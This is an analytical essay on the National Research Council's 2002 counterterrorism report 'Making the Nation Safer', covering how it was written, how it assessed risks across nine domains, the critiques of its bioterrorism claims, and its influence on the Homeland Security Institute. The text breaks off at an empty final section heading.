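# The National Research Council's "Making the Nation Safer" (2002) as a model for assessing catastrophic risks across domains

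## Why the report was written and what it set out to do

The National Research Council's *Making the Nation Safer* (2002) examines how terrorists might cause a catastrophe in the United States and how science, engineering and medicine could prevent one or limit the harm. A committee of 24 people wrote it in about six months, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The committee covered nine areas, including nuclear weapons, power grids and how people behave after an attack. The report is a broad example of a cross-domain assessment, which examines several different dangers with one set of questions so that a government can compare them or plan for them together.

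### The Academies' offer

The National Research Council (NRC) is the working arm of the US National Academies. The oldest academy, the National Academy of Sciences, is a private society of scholars whose 1863 charter from Congress obliges it to advise the federal government on scientific and technical matters. It organised the NRC in 1916 to draw on scientists and engineers at large. Sister bodies for engineering and medicine followed in 1964 and 1970. Committees of volunteers do the advisory work, and a government department or foundation often pays for the study. For example, according to the spring issue of the National Academies' magazine, *InFocus* (2002), the Department of Education sponsored a study on minority pupils in special education.

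Immediately after 11 September, the presidents of the three academies, Bruce Alberts, Wm. A. Wulf and Kenneth Shine, wrote to President George W. Bush and offered their help. They told him that the new war on terrorism would "demand a focus on the complex interplay between technological, sociological ...". On 26 September they brought together leaders from science, technology and health care and former senior officials to consider what the Academies might do. Wulf writes in *The Role of Science and Technology in Homeland Security and Countering Terrorism* that the six-month terrorism study came out of that meeting.

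The government had good reason to want the help. Malakoff and Koenig (2001) reported in *U.S. Science Agencies Begin to Lend a Hand* that individual science agencies moved within hours of the attacks. The Department of Energy's laboratories lent weapons experts to investigators, and the National Science Foundation paid for small robots that searched the wreckage of the World Trade Center. But the agencies coordinated little. The managers of the government's research programmes, worth about $90 billion, did not meet as a group to discuss a joint response until 19 October. Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, called that meeting before the Senate had confirmed him. His post had been empty for a time before he came to Washington, and Bush had turned to the Academies for advice, as Marburger (2002) recalled in a speech to them the next April. He had found their response useful and wanted more.

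The Academies paid for the whole project themselves "to avoid any delay", according to Branscomb (2004), a later paper also titled *Making the Nation Safer*. This probably also meant that nobody had reason to narrow the study to fit one department's responsibilities, since there was no sponsoring agency to please. No single department would have covered the whole subject anyway, which ranged from highly enriched uranium to drinking water.

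### The people and the timetable

Lewis Branscomb and Richard Klausner chaired the committee together. Branscomb, a physicist by training, had been chief scientist at IBM and then taught science policy at Harvard. Klausner, a biologist, had run the National Cancer Institute and by 2002 worked for the Gates Foundation. Their colleagues included the economist Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, the physicist Richard Garwin and a former director of the CIA, James Woolsey. Another 94 people served on eight specialist panels and 46 outside reviewers criticised the draft, which brings the total to 164. (Branscomb later put the number of panel experts at 119. The foreword to the report has 94, and so does Wulf.)

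The committee first met on 19 and 20 December 2001 and settled its conclusions on 13 and 14 May 2002. It timed the report to the administration's own strategy for homeland security. Government Executive's *Scientists set to unveil anti-terrorism ideas in late June* (2002) reported that Branscomb expected to publish shortly before the strategy came out, and Marburger had said in April that the strategy could still take the committee's recommendations into account. The co-chairs presented the report on 25 June 2002 at a joint hearing of the House Science Committee and a Senate subcommittee (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden Calls for "Technology Roadmap" to Fight Terror Against America*, 2002). Bush had already proposed a new Department of Homeland Security on 6 June, too late for the committee to analyse the bill, though it had time to consider the idea of such a department.

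The committee acknowledged in its preface that, because it worked quickly, the report has few references to the scientific literature and does not set out detailed evidence for its findings. The report mostly records what the committee's members agreed on, based on their own experience and what the panels told them. Readers can't check most of its claims from the report alone, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who made them.

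### The three tasks

The terms of reference asked for three things within six months.

1. A framework for applying science and technology against terrorism. It was to describe the range of threats by target, weapon and means of delivery, and to identify the points at which someone could intervene.
2. Research agendas in nine areas. For each one the committee was to find "highly leveraged opportunities", which in plain terms means places where research would buy a lot of safety for the effort.
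3. An examination of cross-cutting issues, including research topics that belong to no single discipline and threats that arise from interdependence, the reliance of one system on another.

Without the last task, the division into areas would have made it easy to miss risks that involve more than one area. Computers control the distribution of energy, so an attack on information technology can also be an attack on the power supply. Specialists who each study only their own area may describe both systems correctly but miss the danger created by the connection between them.

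The committee's charge was to help the government develop an "integrated science and technology program plan", which was more than the committee thought anyone could deliver. Three days after the report's release, Branscomb (2002) told senators in his testimony, *Science and Technology for Homeland Security*, that the report was a technical roadmap for the initial response and added, "It is not a plan." He explained that terrorists change their goals and tactics, so some threats may grow as others shrink. In the committee's own example, if the country hardens every airport, attackers will notice and go elsewhere. A fixed list of projects would become outdated, and Branscomb said the most important conclusion was the need for an organised ability to respond as circumstances change.

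### What counts as catastrophic

The committee started from a common definition of terrorism as an attack on the innocent, outside organised armed conflict, that aims to spread fear and intimidation. It used "catastrophic terrorism" for the larger risk that "the welfare of the many may be held hostage by the few". It conceded in the opening chapter that nobody can quantify this risk or draw a precise line between catastrophic and ordinary terrorism, and it offered two sorts of measure instead of a threshold. "Hard" variables are large numbers of deaths and injuries, and extensive, costly damage to property. "Soft" variables include widespread disruption of society's main functions, loss of public confidence in the government's ability to protect people, injury to the population's way of life and peace of mind, and harm to the economy.

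The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 show why the committee wanted both. Someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, and five people died. The death toll was small, but the committee judged the emotional, psychological and economic effects "enormous". The official response gives some idea of their scale. A technical team in Marburger's office had been working on the contaminated mail since October. The Academies arranged an urgent meeting between scientists and the Postal Service on how to sanitise letters, and then another with the Department of Justice about the letter sent to Senator Patrick Leahy. The death toll could also easily have been higher. The committee asked readers to imagine the same attacker with smallpox, which spreads from person to person. It also thought that a long series of small attacks could add up to serious harm to the nation.

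Including soft consequences makes it hard to say in advance which attacks belong in the study, a difficulty the committee did not address. These consequences depend on how the public and the government react as well as on what the attacker does, so the same release of the same agent might be a catastrophe in one year and a brief disruption in another. Still, I think most readers of the anthrax case would agree that leaving soft consequences out would have been worse.

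The committee multiplied the likelihood of an attack by the severity of its consequences, and held that the product helps to decide how much cost and disruption society should accept to prevent it. For likelihood, it suggested looking at how easy the attack would be, including whether it takes many people or one, whether it needs an insider such as a reactor operator or a network administrator, and whether it requires the money and organisation of a state or could be done in a garage. These are sensible questions, and a person with no access to secret intelligence can at least begin to answer them, but the answers don't produce a probability. In an interview with Baker (2002), in *Expert Voice*, Branscomb said that making a crude nuclear bomb from about 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium would not be very hard, but that no one could calculate how hard it was to get the uranium, and so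 the risk was "unknowable".

### Two trends

The committee had seen one very large attack and one small one, but it expected terrorism to become a major threat throughout the century because of two trends and their combined effect.

Competition and a tradition of openness had pushed transport, energy, communications and health care towards the greatest possible efficiency. The committee argued that economic systems, like ecological ones, tend to become less resilient as they become more efficient. A local disruption can then grow into a widespread failure, and because the systems are tightly linked, trouble in one soon spreads to the others.

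In a 2004 paper, Branscomb explains how companies' efforts to save money leave the country more vulnerable. Very large transformers are expensive and seldom fail, so a power company may depend on a single unit with no substitute. Spare parts cost money, so firms keep too few to restore service quickly. Economies of scale concentrate production in several large firms, as in his example of chicken processing. Companies also save by relying on systems run by others, so safe transport comes to depend on electric power and secure computer networks. Each choice is reasonable for the firm, which sees the saving every year but cannot reliably estimate the risk of an attack. Private companies own about 85 percent of US infrastructure, by an estimate Branscomb takes from the President's science advisory council, so the government could not fix the problem alone.

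The claim that efficiency reduces resilience is plausible, but the committee asserted it more than demonstrated it, and there are exceptions. Branscomb himself thought that firms could sometimes find protective measures that also cut costs or improved the product, and he was somewhat encouraged by the way many had handled the Y2K computer problem.

The other trend is that, as technology advances, ever smaller groups acquire the means of mass destruction. The committee could point to the autumn of 2001, when an organisation with no formal tie to any country carried out the September attacks and a single person could conceivably have sent the anthrax. It also cited Gerald Holton, who had warned a conference in 1976 about terrorists operating across borders with a state's money and technical help. A group with such support might obtain weapons that only a government could afford to develop.

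The hijackers of 11 September did not need a "weapon of mass destruction". Branscomb pointed out that a fully fuelled airliner was not one under US law, because it did not come from a military system designed for that purpose. He thought nuclear, biological and chemical arms were perhaps the most lethal threats, but also the hardest for terrorists to get without a competent government behind them. Fertiliser, fuel oil and railway tank cars of toxic chemicals are much easier to get. His list of things that the pursuit of efficiency has concentrated includes the great load of fuel in the largest passenger jets, which also made the hijacked aircraft so destructive. The two trends are therefore connected, because an efficient economy provides attackers with many of their weapons as well as their targets.

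The committee thought the United States was especially vulnerable to terrorism. The country's military strength left virtually no other way to attack it, and the freedom and mobility that Americans value made attacks easier to carry out.

### What the study left out

*Making the Nation Safer* focused on vulnerability at home and how to make targets harder to hit, limit the damage and recover faster. The committee agreed that diplomacy, military action and intelligence gathering had critical roles, but it left them out, along with the question of how terrorism originates and what sustains it. The report also gave little attention to other countries, and the three academy presidents attributed this to the fast schedule in their foreword.

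That is a large omission, and Branscomb did not play it down. His 2004 paper sorts the possible policies into foreign policy, domestic policing and the technical protection of targets, and places the report in the last group. He wrote that technical measures can only make the terrorist's task more difficult and its results less serious. To reduce the number of attacks, a country must find the terrorists or, in the long run, ensure that fewer people want to become terrorists. He even wrote that "only a farsighted foreign policy" could make the United States and its allies safer. He defended the narrower study by arguing that foreign policy takes a very long time and may fail, while policing can threaten the civil liberties it is supposed to protect. Since neither is certain to work, he thought it would be irresponsible not to reduce vulnerability as well. This is a fair argument for doing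 the technical work, but an official cannot use it to decide how to divide a budget between better air filters and more diplomats.

### The commissions before 2001

Others had already made many of the National Research Council committee's points about government. Several high-level commissions, most of them set up after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, had examined the terrorist threat, and the committee drew on four in particular.

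The Marsh Commission reported in 1997 that some of the basic technology for protecting critical infrastructure already existed but needed wide deployment, and that other areas needed more research. In 2000 the Bremer Commission asked the President for a long-term research programme on catastrophic terrorism. Its chairman, L. Paul Bremer, later sat on the NRC committee. In December 2000 the Gilmore Commission found that the country had "no coherent, functional national strategy for combating terrorism", called the federal effort "fragmented, uncoordinated, and politically unaccountable", and wanted the next President to send Congress a strategy within a year of taking office. In February 2001 the Hart-Rudman Commission judged the weakness of American research and education a greater threat over the next quarter-century than any conventional war. It recommended, among other things, a stronger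 role for the President's science adviser, but President Bush had no confirmed science adviser when the attacks came seven months later.

The committee wrote that these reports "were largely ignored until 9/11". It did not go through their recommendations one by one to show this, and the judgement is a little harsh on the Marsh Commission, whose work led to a presidential directive on infrastructure protection in 1998. The committee said it agreed with the earlier reports about where the country was vulnerable and about the government's need to organise itself better. It claimed to differ from them in scope and in trying to combine scientific responses from many disciplines.

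The committee therefore had four warnings that good advice can go unused. Branscomb told the Senate that research and technology do nothing to protect the country unless the research is exploited and the technology is manufactured and deployed. That is why the committee, a group of mostly technical experts with a mostly technical charge, also considered how the federal government should be equipped to act on its recommendations.

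## How the committee surveyed nine domains

The committee had six months to cover the whole subject, so it divided it into parts that specialists could study at the same time. Eight panels, each led by a committee member, did most of this work between January and March 2002. Most panels met three times, and they heard scores of briefings from federal officials and other experts. The committee then wrote the report from the panels' material and took sole responsibility for it.

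### Nine areas and eight panels

The nine areas became nine chapters, and one panel covered both energy and cities.

| Area | Panel |
|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Nuclear and Radiological Issues |
| Human and agricultural health systems | Biological Sciences |
| Toxic chemicals and explosive materials | Chemical Issues |
| Information technology | Information Technology |
| Energy systems | Energy Facilities, Cities, and Fixed Infrastructure |
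| Cities and fixed infrastructure | Energy Facilities, Cities, and Fixed Infrastructure |
| Transportation systems | Transportation |
| The response of people to terrorism | Behavioral, Social, and Institutional Issues |
| Complex and interdependent systems | Systems Analysis and Systems Engineering |

These areas differ in kind. The nuclear and chemical chapters are mainly about weapons, while energy, transport and cities are mainly targets. The last area is largely a way of analysing the others. The categories also overlap. The National Research Council explained in the introduction that a system can be a means of attack, a target or a means of response, and that most systems are more than one of these. An airliner can be both a weapon and a target. Attackers may want to disable a telephone network that rescuers need to coordinate their work.

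The mixed division allows double counting. A toxic release inside a large building belongs under both chemicals and cities, and both chapters call for research on it, so anyone who added up the danger area by area would count that attack twice. But a division by weapon alone would have left no obvious place for the power grid, which an attacker could damage in several ways. The committee's division at least gave the people who run such systems their own chapter.

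### The same questions for every panel

Every panel received the same instructions. It had to describe what the country could already do against the threats in its area, judge the state of knowledge, and propose a research strategy. It also had to identify what kept people from using existing technology and what policies would help bring new technology into use. The committee wanted quick improvements as well as ideas that might take five years or more to produce results.

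The panels could place their proposals on a timeline that runs from before an attack to its aftermath:

- **Intelligence and surveillance:** watching people and groups, and also dangerous materials.
- **Prevention:** disrupting terrorist networks and keeping the means of mass destruction away from them.
- **Protection:** making targets harder to damage, or people harder to infect, for example through vaccination.
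- **Interdiction:** detecting an imminent attack and stopping it.
- **Response and recovery:** limiting casualties and restoring essential services.
- **Attribution:** finding out who was responsible.

Analysis and invention support all six. The boundaries between the six are loose. The committee's example of interdiction, the campaign against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, would fit just as well under prevention.

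The timeline is most useful for showing where defence has the best chance of working. For nuclear threats, intelligence and international cooperation at the start matter most, because once terrorists have obtained certain nuclear materials, few opportunities remain to prevent their use. The committee thought that a biological attack was relatively easy to start but open to many kinds of intervention afterwards. The report's chapter on the subject, *Human and Agricultural Health Systems*, describes how an alert doctor at a local hospital prompted an investigation of West Nile virus early enough for officials to intervene before the outbreak became widespread. In a power grid, companies can put physical barriers around vital equipment before an attack, and operators can isolate a failing part of the network afterwards to stop the trouble from spreading.

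The committee regarded the threat of retaliation as the most effective defence against nuclear attack, and a government can't retaliate until it knows who attacked. Although attribution comes last on the timeline, the prospect of it may therefore deter an attack.

An official can use this contrast without knowing how likely any of the attacks is, for instance as a reason not to divide a nuclear budget equally among the six phases. But the instructions steered the panels towards what science could contribute rather than how much danger the country faced. If science could do little about a serious threat, a panel would have found few "highly leveraged opportunities" and had less to recommend. The panels also had no common unit for reporting, so "high priority" in transport may not have meant the same as in health.

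### Ranking within an area

The committee set priorities within each area. According to the report's executive summary, which also appears in the National Research Council's *Countering Bioterrorism* (2002), the committee considered how difficult a particular attack would be to launch and how feasible it would be to limit the damage and recover. The summary gives no formula for combining these judgements. It includes three or four recommendations from each area.

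This method works best when the alternatives resemble each other. A nuclear explosion would do far more harm than a device that scatters radioactive material, which the committee expected to cause panic and economic loss but few deaths. Still, the same specialists understand both and can judge whether a given detector or safeguard would help, whereas nobody has comparable experience of both nuclear weapons and water systems.

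However, ease of attack is only a substitute for likelihood, because a group may have no interest in an attack it could easily carry out. The committee acknowledged that a definitive ranking, even within an area, would require information about terrorists' intentions and abilities. The summary also gives each area about the same space, with three or four recommendations, whether or not the dangers are equally great.

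### Why there was no single list

The committee explains in the preface why the report has no overall ranking. Neither the panels nor the committee knew of a clear method for making one, and the committee had not seen classified intelligence about terrorists' capabilities or intentions. Only the nuclear panel had used classified information. The committee offered 14 initiatives that spanned the areas, seven for immediate action and seven for research, based partly on what earlier commissions had written about the threat. But it presented them as examples and left the final ranking to the government.

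That was a limitation for the officials who had to divide up the homeland security budget. The administration had proposed about $38 billion for fiscal year 2003, and one estimate put the research share at about $2.8 billion.

An example with invented numbers shows why multiplying likelihood by severity doesn't settle the order.

| Invented attack | Chance in a year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
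|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10 to 1,000 |
| B | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | 200 | 20 to 100 |

Expected deaths are the average over a very long period if the chances stayed the same. If attack A has a yearly chance below 1 in 5,000, B is worse even on the lowest estimate for B. If A's chance is above 1 in 1,000, A is worse even on the highest estimate for B. Between those figures, the ranking depends on both guesses. It therefore depends on whether an attack that has never happened should be expected about once in 500 years or once in 5,000, and no historical record is long enough to show which.

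Secret intelligence might help if it revealed a group preparing a particular attack. Usually it would reveal nothing, either because there was no plot or because the agencies had missed one. The committee's lack of access to intelligence was therefore a smaller obstacle than its lack of a method.

Even a reliable ranking of attacks would not be enough to choose among protective measures, because the government also needs to know what each measure costs and how much harm it prevents. A cheap precaution against a lesser danger may be a better purchase than an expensive one that might not work against a greater danger. The table also counts only deaths, although the committee's idea of catastrophe included disruption and lost confidence.

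### Attackers who change targets

The calculation is harder when attackers respond to the defence, as in the committee's example of hardened airports. The committee therefore warned against concentrating too heavily on particular targets.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a successful attack on either of two targets would cause a loss of 1,000. An attack on the first succeeds with probability 0.6 and an attack on the second with probability 0.5. An attacker who knows this chooses the first, for an expected loss of 600. The government then strengthens the first target until the probability falls to 0.2. If the attacker still attacks the first target, the expected loss falls to 200, a reduction of 400. If the attacker switches to the second, the expected loss is 500, a reduction of only 100.

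All of that 100 comes from lowering the first probability from 0.6 to 0.5. Lowering it further, to 0.2, saves nothing against an attacker who switches, because the second target is by then the better choice. To save the full 400, the government would have to lower both probabilities to 0.2. The value of protecting one target therefore depends on how well the other is protected, and scoring each measure separately will produce some badly wrong scores. The committee seems to have understood this, since it wrote that its recommendations "should not be judged or acted upon individually".

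Real attackers are less flexible and less well informed than the one in the example. A group that knows how to make truck bombs can switch to another building more easily than to computer sabotage. Defenders may also deter attackers by making the chance of success hard to estimate, which is partly why the committee favoured several connected layers of security in transport.

A red team, a group that attacks a system or plan to find its weaknesses, is one way to study an adaptive adversary without claiming to know probabilities. A "blue team" then designs countermeasures. The committee took its example from Ashton Carter, one of its members. When the United States developed its first stealth aircraft, the Air Force had a red team try to detect and shoot them down, and the blue team had to fix each weakness the red team found. The exercise can expose a flaw that nobody had thought to rank,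 but officials can't use it to predict how often real enemies will try to exploit that flaw.

### What the areas had in common

After the separate studies, the committee looked for ideas that had come up repeatedly. It listed seven general principles:

1. Find and repair the weakest links.
2. Use several layers of defence and do not rely on the outer one alone.
3. Install "circuit breakers" that isolate a failing part and stabilise the rest.
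4. Build security into the original design where possible.
5. Keep systems flexible enough to modify when an unforeseen threat appears.
6. Design for the people who will use the system, especially emergency workers.
7. Prefer measures that also make a business more productive or give it something new to sell.

*Making the Nation Safer* also identified seven subjects that could reduce vulnerability in several areas at once: systems modelling, data management, sensors, mobile robots, the computer systems that control industrial equipment, access controls such as biometrics, and human and organisational factors. Sensors are the clearest case, because the chapters on nuclear threats, health, chemicals, transport and cities all include calls for better ways to detect hazards.

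This search partly made up for the missing list. If a sensor or a public health laboratory is useful against many dangers, the government can justify funding it without first deciding which danger is most likely. The same reasoning supports measures that help in ordinary life, such as faster diagnosis of natural disease.

But a preference for shared solutions is biased against measures that help in only one domain. Guarding highly enriched uranium does almost nothing for water supplies or computer networks, yet it may still be more important than any sensor. The principles are also too general to settle many arguments. "Repair the weakest links" is sound advice for an engineer with one pipeline, but a government with nine areas must first work out which links are weakest, which again requires ranking.

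Interdependence was harder to deal with. The committee could name many connections between domains. Telecommunications, food and water all rely on electricity, for example, and an attack on emergency workers' communications would make a simultaneous bombing deadlier. Scoring each domain separately would miss that extra harm. The committee wrote that people needed to understand these connections better before they could decide which parts of the energy system most deserved protection, and it recommended computer simulations to study them. It left most of the measuring to later researchers.

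### What the committee kept out of the public report

The committee had to be specific enough to show how science could help but vague enough to be of no use to terrorists, so it often replaced the details it had with generic descriptions. The nuclear panel put its classified material in a separate annex, and the public report contains an unclassified chapter on the subject.

That was a reasonable precaution, but it made a report with few references even harder to check. Outside reviewers provided some protection against error, and two people appointed by the National Research Council made sure that the committee considered their comments, but the comments are confidential. The reviewers' names show that competent people read a draft, but not that they agreed with it, because nobody asked them to endorse the conclusions and they did not see the final draft before its release.

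### How easily could terrorists make biological weapons?

The report's reliance on expert judgement shows in one prominent claim, for which neither the executive summary nor the full chapter cites a source. The summary states that "just a few individuals" with specialised skills and access to a laboratory could easily and cheaply produce a range of lethal biological weapons. The chapter makes the same claim but adds that "it is no trivial matter to disseminate or disperse such agents across large populations". The summary omits this qualification, so an official who read only the summary would have come away with a more alarming picture than the specialists had given.

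Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, has argued for years that officials and experts greatly exaggerated what terrorists could do with biological weapons. According to a review of one of his books in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he also considers the exaggeration irresponsible. His evidence is mainly the short history of attempts. *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* describes a cult in Oregon that used salmonella in 1984 in a failed effort to influence a local election. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop biological weapons between 1990 and 1993 but never obtained a strain that could cause disease. Al-Qaeda's project in Afghanistan also failed to obtain one, and had barely begun when allied forces overran it in 2001.

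He treats the anthrax letters as the exception. In August 2008 the FBI named as the sender a scientist who had worked for 27 years at the US Army's infectious disease institute. The scientist had died before he could face trial. If the FBI was right, the letters showed what a trained insider could do, which is very little evidence of an international terrorist group's abilities.

Leitenberg also distinguishes a vulnerability assessment, which estimates how much harm an attack would do if it succeeded, from a threat assessment, which examines whether anyone has the ability and intention to carry it out. He thinks Washington kept presenting the first as the second. He adds that the warnings themselves could be dangerous. In 1999 al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to produce.

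Leitenberg does not name *Making the Nation Safer* in that chapter or in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009), an essay that makes much of the same case. He mostly criticizes later officials, commissions and exercises. The closest he comes is a note in the chapter that says Margaret Hamburg, a member of the 2002 committee, was at the forefront of those who stressed the bioterrorist threat. His argument bears on the report's claim, but he did not write it as a criticism of the report.

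The committee's defenders can fairly reply that the claim concerned people with specialised skills and a laboratory, and that the FBI's suspect had both. The committee was also advising on research that would take years to complete, so it had reason to consider what terrorists might learn to do as well as what they could do in 2002. A few failures don't rule out a later success. If the invented attack A had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, there would be a 78 percent chance of no such attack in 25 years.

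Leitenberg's evidence is stronger than an absence of attacks, though. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda worked on these weapons for years and failed at an early stage. That counts heavily against the word "easily", and the Oregon and Japanese cases had already happened when the committee met. "A few skilled people could do it, and most who tried have failed" would have been closer to the evidence. If the committee had needed to support its sentence with references, someone would probably have noticed that the evidence didn't fit.

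Leitenberg is less convincing when he objects to assuming an adaptive adversary. He was criticising a later Academies committee's advice on a government model of biological attacks, and he argued that no known terrorist group had the abilities such an adversary would need. That may be true of choosing among pathogens, but it does not apply to the simpler adaptation the 2002 committee had in mind, because a group with no knowledge of microbiology can still avoid a guarded building and attack an unguarded one.

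The committee argued that money for defence against bioterrorism would also protect people from natural disease, so a mistaken estimate by the experts would do less harm. Leitenberg replies that much of the later spending had no such benefit. By his count, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases awarded 306 grants for research on the anthrax bacterium between 2003 and 2009, and 20 for *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that was killing 15,000 to 20,000 Americans a year. The National Academies chapter had itself warned that studying bioterrorism agents alone would probably give a poor return.

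## What the report recommended and what became of the advice

The committee declined to rank its nine areas against one another. Branscomb counted 134 recommendations in the report, on subjects ranging from Russian uranium to the chlorine in tap water.

For nuclear threats, the National Research Council recommended that the United States and Russia speed up the dilution of highly enriched uranium until less than 20 percent of it was uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible. For water, it recommended research on how long germs and poisons last in pipes that still contain some chlorine. It suggested using the more advanced fire-rating practices of Europe, Australia and New Zealand until American research on buildings was ready. It also advised cities to check whether their emergency operations centres could survive an attack. New York's had been in the World Trade Center, which Branscomb,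 in his 2004 paper for the National Research Council, called "surely not a good choice". The committee also wanted the government to prepare a technically credible spokesperson, seen by the public as outside politics, to explain the real dangers after a radiological attack. Branscomb thought that people who knew nothing about radiation might panic and do more harm than the radiation.

The committee singled out 14 initiatives, which appear in the Harvard Gazette article *NAS 'terror report' calls for action*. Several of the research topics are longer-term versions of the immediate measures.

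| Do at once | Research urgently |
|---|---|
| Protect nuclear weapons and materials | Sensors and surveillance systems |
| Ensure the supply and distribution of vaccines | Vaccines and treatments for diseases that lack good ones |
| Secure transport, especially shipping containers and toxic or flammable loads | Computer security |
| Protect energy systems | A flexible, adaptive power grid |
| Improve ventilation in buildings | Air filtration and decontamination |
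| Improve communications for emergency workers | Better technology for emergency workers |
| Choose trusted spokespeople | Standards for blast- and fire-resistant buildings |

The committee did not estimate what the new technologies would cost, as Nextgov's *Invest in tech tools* pointed out a week later. Officials could therefore learn from the list which measures experts thought worthwhile, but not what they would have to give up to carry them out.

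### Why a list was not enough

In *Preparing for Reality* (2002), the record of a Senate Governmental Affairs Committee hearing, Branscomb says that the biggest difficulty in using scientific talent is understanding the problems in the first place: what the threats and weak points are, how to analyse the risk, and how to find out whether a technology works. He told the senators that the report was not an "R&D list of things to fund". The country had too many weak points to give them all the same effort, and both the threats and the possible defences would keep changing, so somebody had to keep setting priorities.

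The government was badly organized for this, because the agencies that did innovative research overlapped very little with those that guarded borders or responded to disasters. During the Cold War the armed forces had been the main customers for security research. Branscomb told VOA's *Experts* (2002) that the customers were now hundreds of thousands of emergency workers and local officials. His co-chair, Richard Klausner, added that agencies in charge of borders or the mail would have to say what technology they needed and judge what inventors offered them, although they had little tradition of scientific work. Congress's auditors had found in September 2001 that the management of counterterrorism research was "highly dependent on voluntary coordination mechanisms".

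The committee gave so much attention to institutions because even a better sensor would help only with the threats it could detect, and a competent staff could notice when the country needed a different one.

### The Homeland Security Institute

In Recommendation 12.2 the National Research Council proposed a Homeland Security Institute to serve whichever office set the government's priorities. It would have seven functions:

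- Analyse and simulate infrastructure, to find its vulnerabilities and see whether protective systems reduce them.
- Compare the costs and benefits of different ways to improve security, including how they are distributed.
- Use red teams to test the protection of likely targets.
- Identify where emergency services need common standards so that their equipment works together.
- Help agencies set up test beds for new technology.
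- Design measures of success and use them to evaluate programmes across the government.
- Design exercises and simulations, and help to run them.

The work needed more specialists than the White House offices could hold, perhaps a few hundred by Branscomb's estimate. The committee wanted a dedicated non-profit body under contract to the government because such a body can set its own pay, hire hard-to-find experts and subcontract work without following the government's purchasing rules. The Defense Department already relied on similar organisations, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and the part of the RAND Corporation that worked for the Air Force.

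The committee also insisted that the government assign all these tasks to one organisation. People who model a power grid learn things that a red team can use, and a method for finding weak points in one system may work in another. The Institute was also to study attacks on several systems at once.

In effect, the committee had no method for comparing dangers across areas, so it proposed a permanent staff who could develop one. The staff would have had more time and perhaps better access to classified information, but some of the difficulty would have remained, because simulating how a blackout would spread from a damaged substation doesn't show how likely anyone is to attack the substation.

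Independence was another difficulty, because the Institute was to judge the government's security programmes while depending on the government for money and assignments. As a non-profit body it had no shareholders to please, but it still had a reason to please the government.

### A chief technical officer

The committee had planned the Institute before Bush proposed the new department. After he did, it added that the department would need an undersecretary for technology to guide research across the department, including work unrelated to terrorism, such as the Coast Guard's methods for cleaning up oil spills. Most importantly, the undersecretary would obtain help from the scientific agencies that remained outside the department.

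Bush's bill put research under a division concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Branscomb, giving his own opinion and not the committee's, predicted in written testimony that this division would neglect explosives, industrial chemicals, contaminated food and attacks on computers. The attacks that led to the bill used hijacked airliners, which did not count as weapons of mass destruction, so similar attacks would have fallen outside the division's main concern.

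He also saw three ways for the new department to use scientists in other government agencies. It could absorb those agencies, which nobody wanted. It could take over their research money and pay them to do the work, but he thought this would produce the kind of micromanagement that people criticised in the Department of Energy's dealings with its laboratories. He preferred the third way, a strong White House office that would set a strategy and make sure each agency had money in its own budget for its share of the work.

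### What Congress took from the report

Members of Congress received the report warmly. Senator Wyden called it "simultaneously troubling and promising", according to his office, and was glad it included an idea from his earlier bill, a volunteer corps of technical experts for emergencies. Early coverage by VOA and Nextgov mostly repeated the committee's arguments.

The administration was more reserved. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Science Committee to Draft Legislation on S&T and Homeland Security* (2002) describes a second House hearing a few days after the first. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, cited the report when he pressed Marburger for a research undersecretary with broader responsibilities, and said he liked the proposed Institute. Marburger said only that it was "an interesting idea" that deserved consideration.

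Congress created an undersecretary for science and technology, but it is hard to say how much the report influenced that decision. The House Committee on Science argued, much as Branscomb had, that research mattered to every part of homeland security. Yet the Senate committee that heard Branscomb's testimony had approved a bill with a separate science and technology office before Bush announced his plan. Boehlert's remarks show that supporters could cite the report as a respected authority, which probably helped, but Congress might have created the position without it.

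The evidence for the Institute is much stronger. The House Science Committee wrote that it had adopted the idea "as recommended" in *Making the Nation Safer*. In a press release, *Woolsey Amendment Improves Homeland Security*, Rep. Lynn Woolsey also credited the report for the amendment that added the Institute to the bill on the House floor. (She should not be confused with James Woolsey, the former CIA director on the NRC committee.) She doubted that the bill was the right way to deal with terrorism, but thought the Institute would improve its chances.

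The wording of the law also supports this. In the US Code's *Homeland Security Institute* (2019), seven of the eight listed duties follow the committee's seven functions closely, sometimes almost word for word. Congress replaced the term "red teaming" with "evaluation" and added the preparation of technology plans. The committee had wanted all the functions in one place, but the law let the Secretary of Homeland Security choose the duties, which "may" include those on the list.

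Even the idea for the Institute was not wholly new. The political scientist Joseph Nye had proposed a research corporation on terrorism in the *New York Times* two weeks after the attacks, as the NRC committee acknowledged. The White House's *The National Strategy for Homeland Security*, published in July 2002, also includes plans for independent analysis and red teams, but its science chapter does not mention the report. The White House may have borrowed from the committee, or both may have drawn on decades of Pentagon practice. Without the explicit credits from the House, the Institute would also be a weak example of the report's influence.

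### The Institute's short life

The Homeland Security Act became law on 25 November 2002 and originally required the Homeland Security Institute to close three years after the Act took effect. The Department of Homeland Security did not set up the Institute until 2004, under a contract with the non-profit company Analytic Services, so the Institute would have had less than two years to operate. In October 2004 Congress changed the limit to five years from the Institute's establishment.

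When that time ran out in 2009, the department used a more general power to set up two centres, one for studies and analysis, run by Analytic Services, and one for systems engineering, run by the MITRE Corporation. This divided some of the work that the committee had wanted to keep together. In 2016 RAND took over the analytical role with the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which carried out a 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks. A 2010 bill in the House of Representatives had a section headed "Elimination of Homeland Security Institute", but the 2019 edition of the US Code still contained the law that established the Institute.

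The committee therefore got much of the lasting analytical capacity it asked for, but not the single lasting institution. A change of contractor can disperse the experience that made it worthwhile to keep the tasks together. The existence of such a centre also does not prove that officials base their priorities on its analysis.

### The replacement transformer

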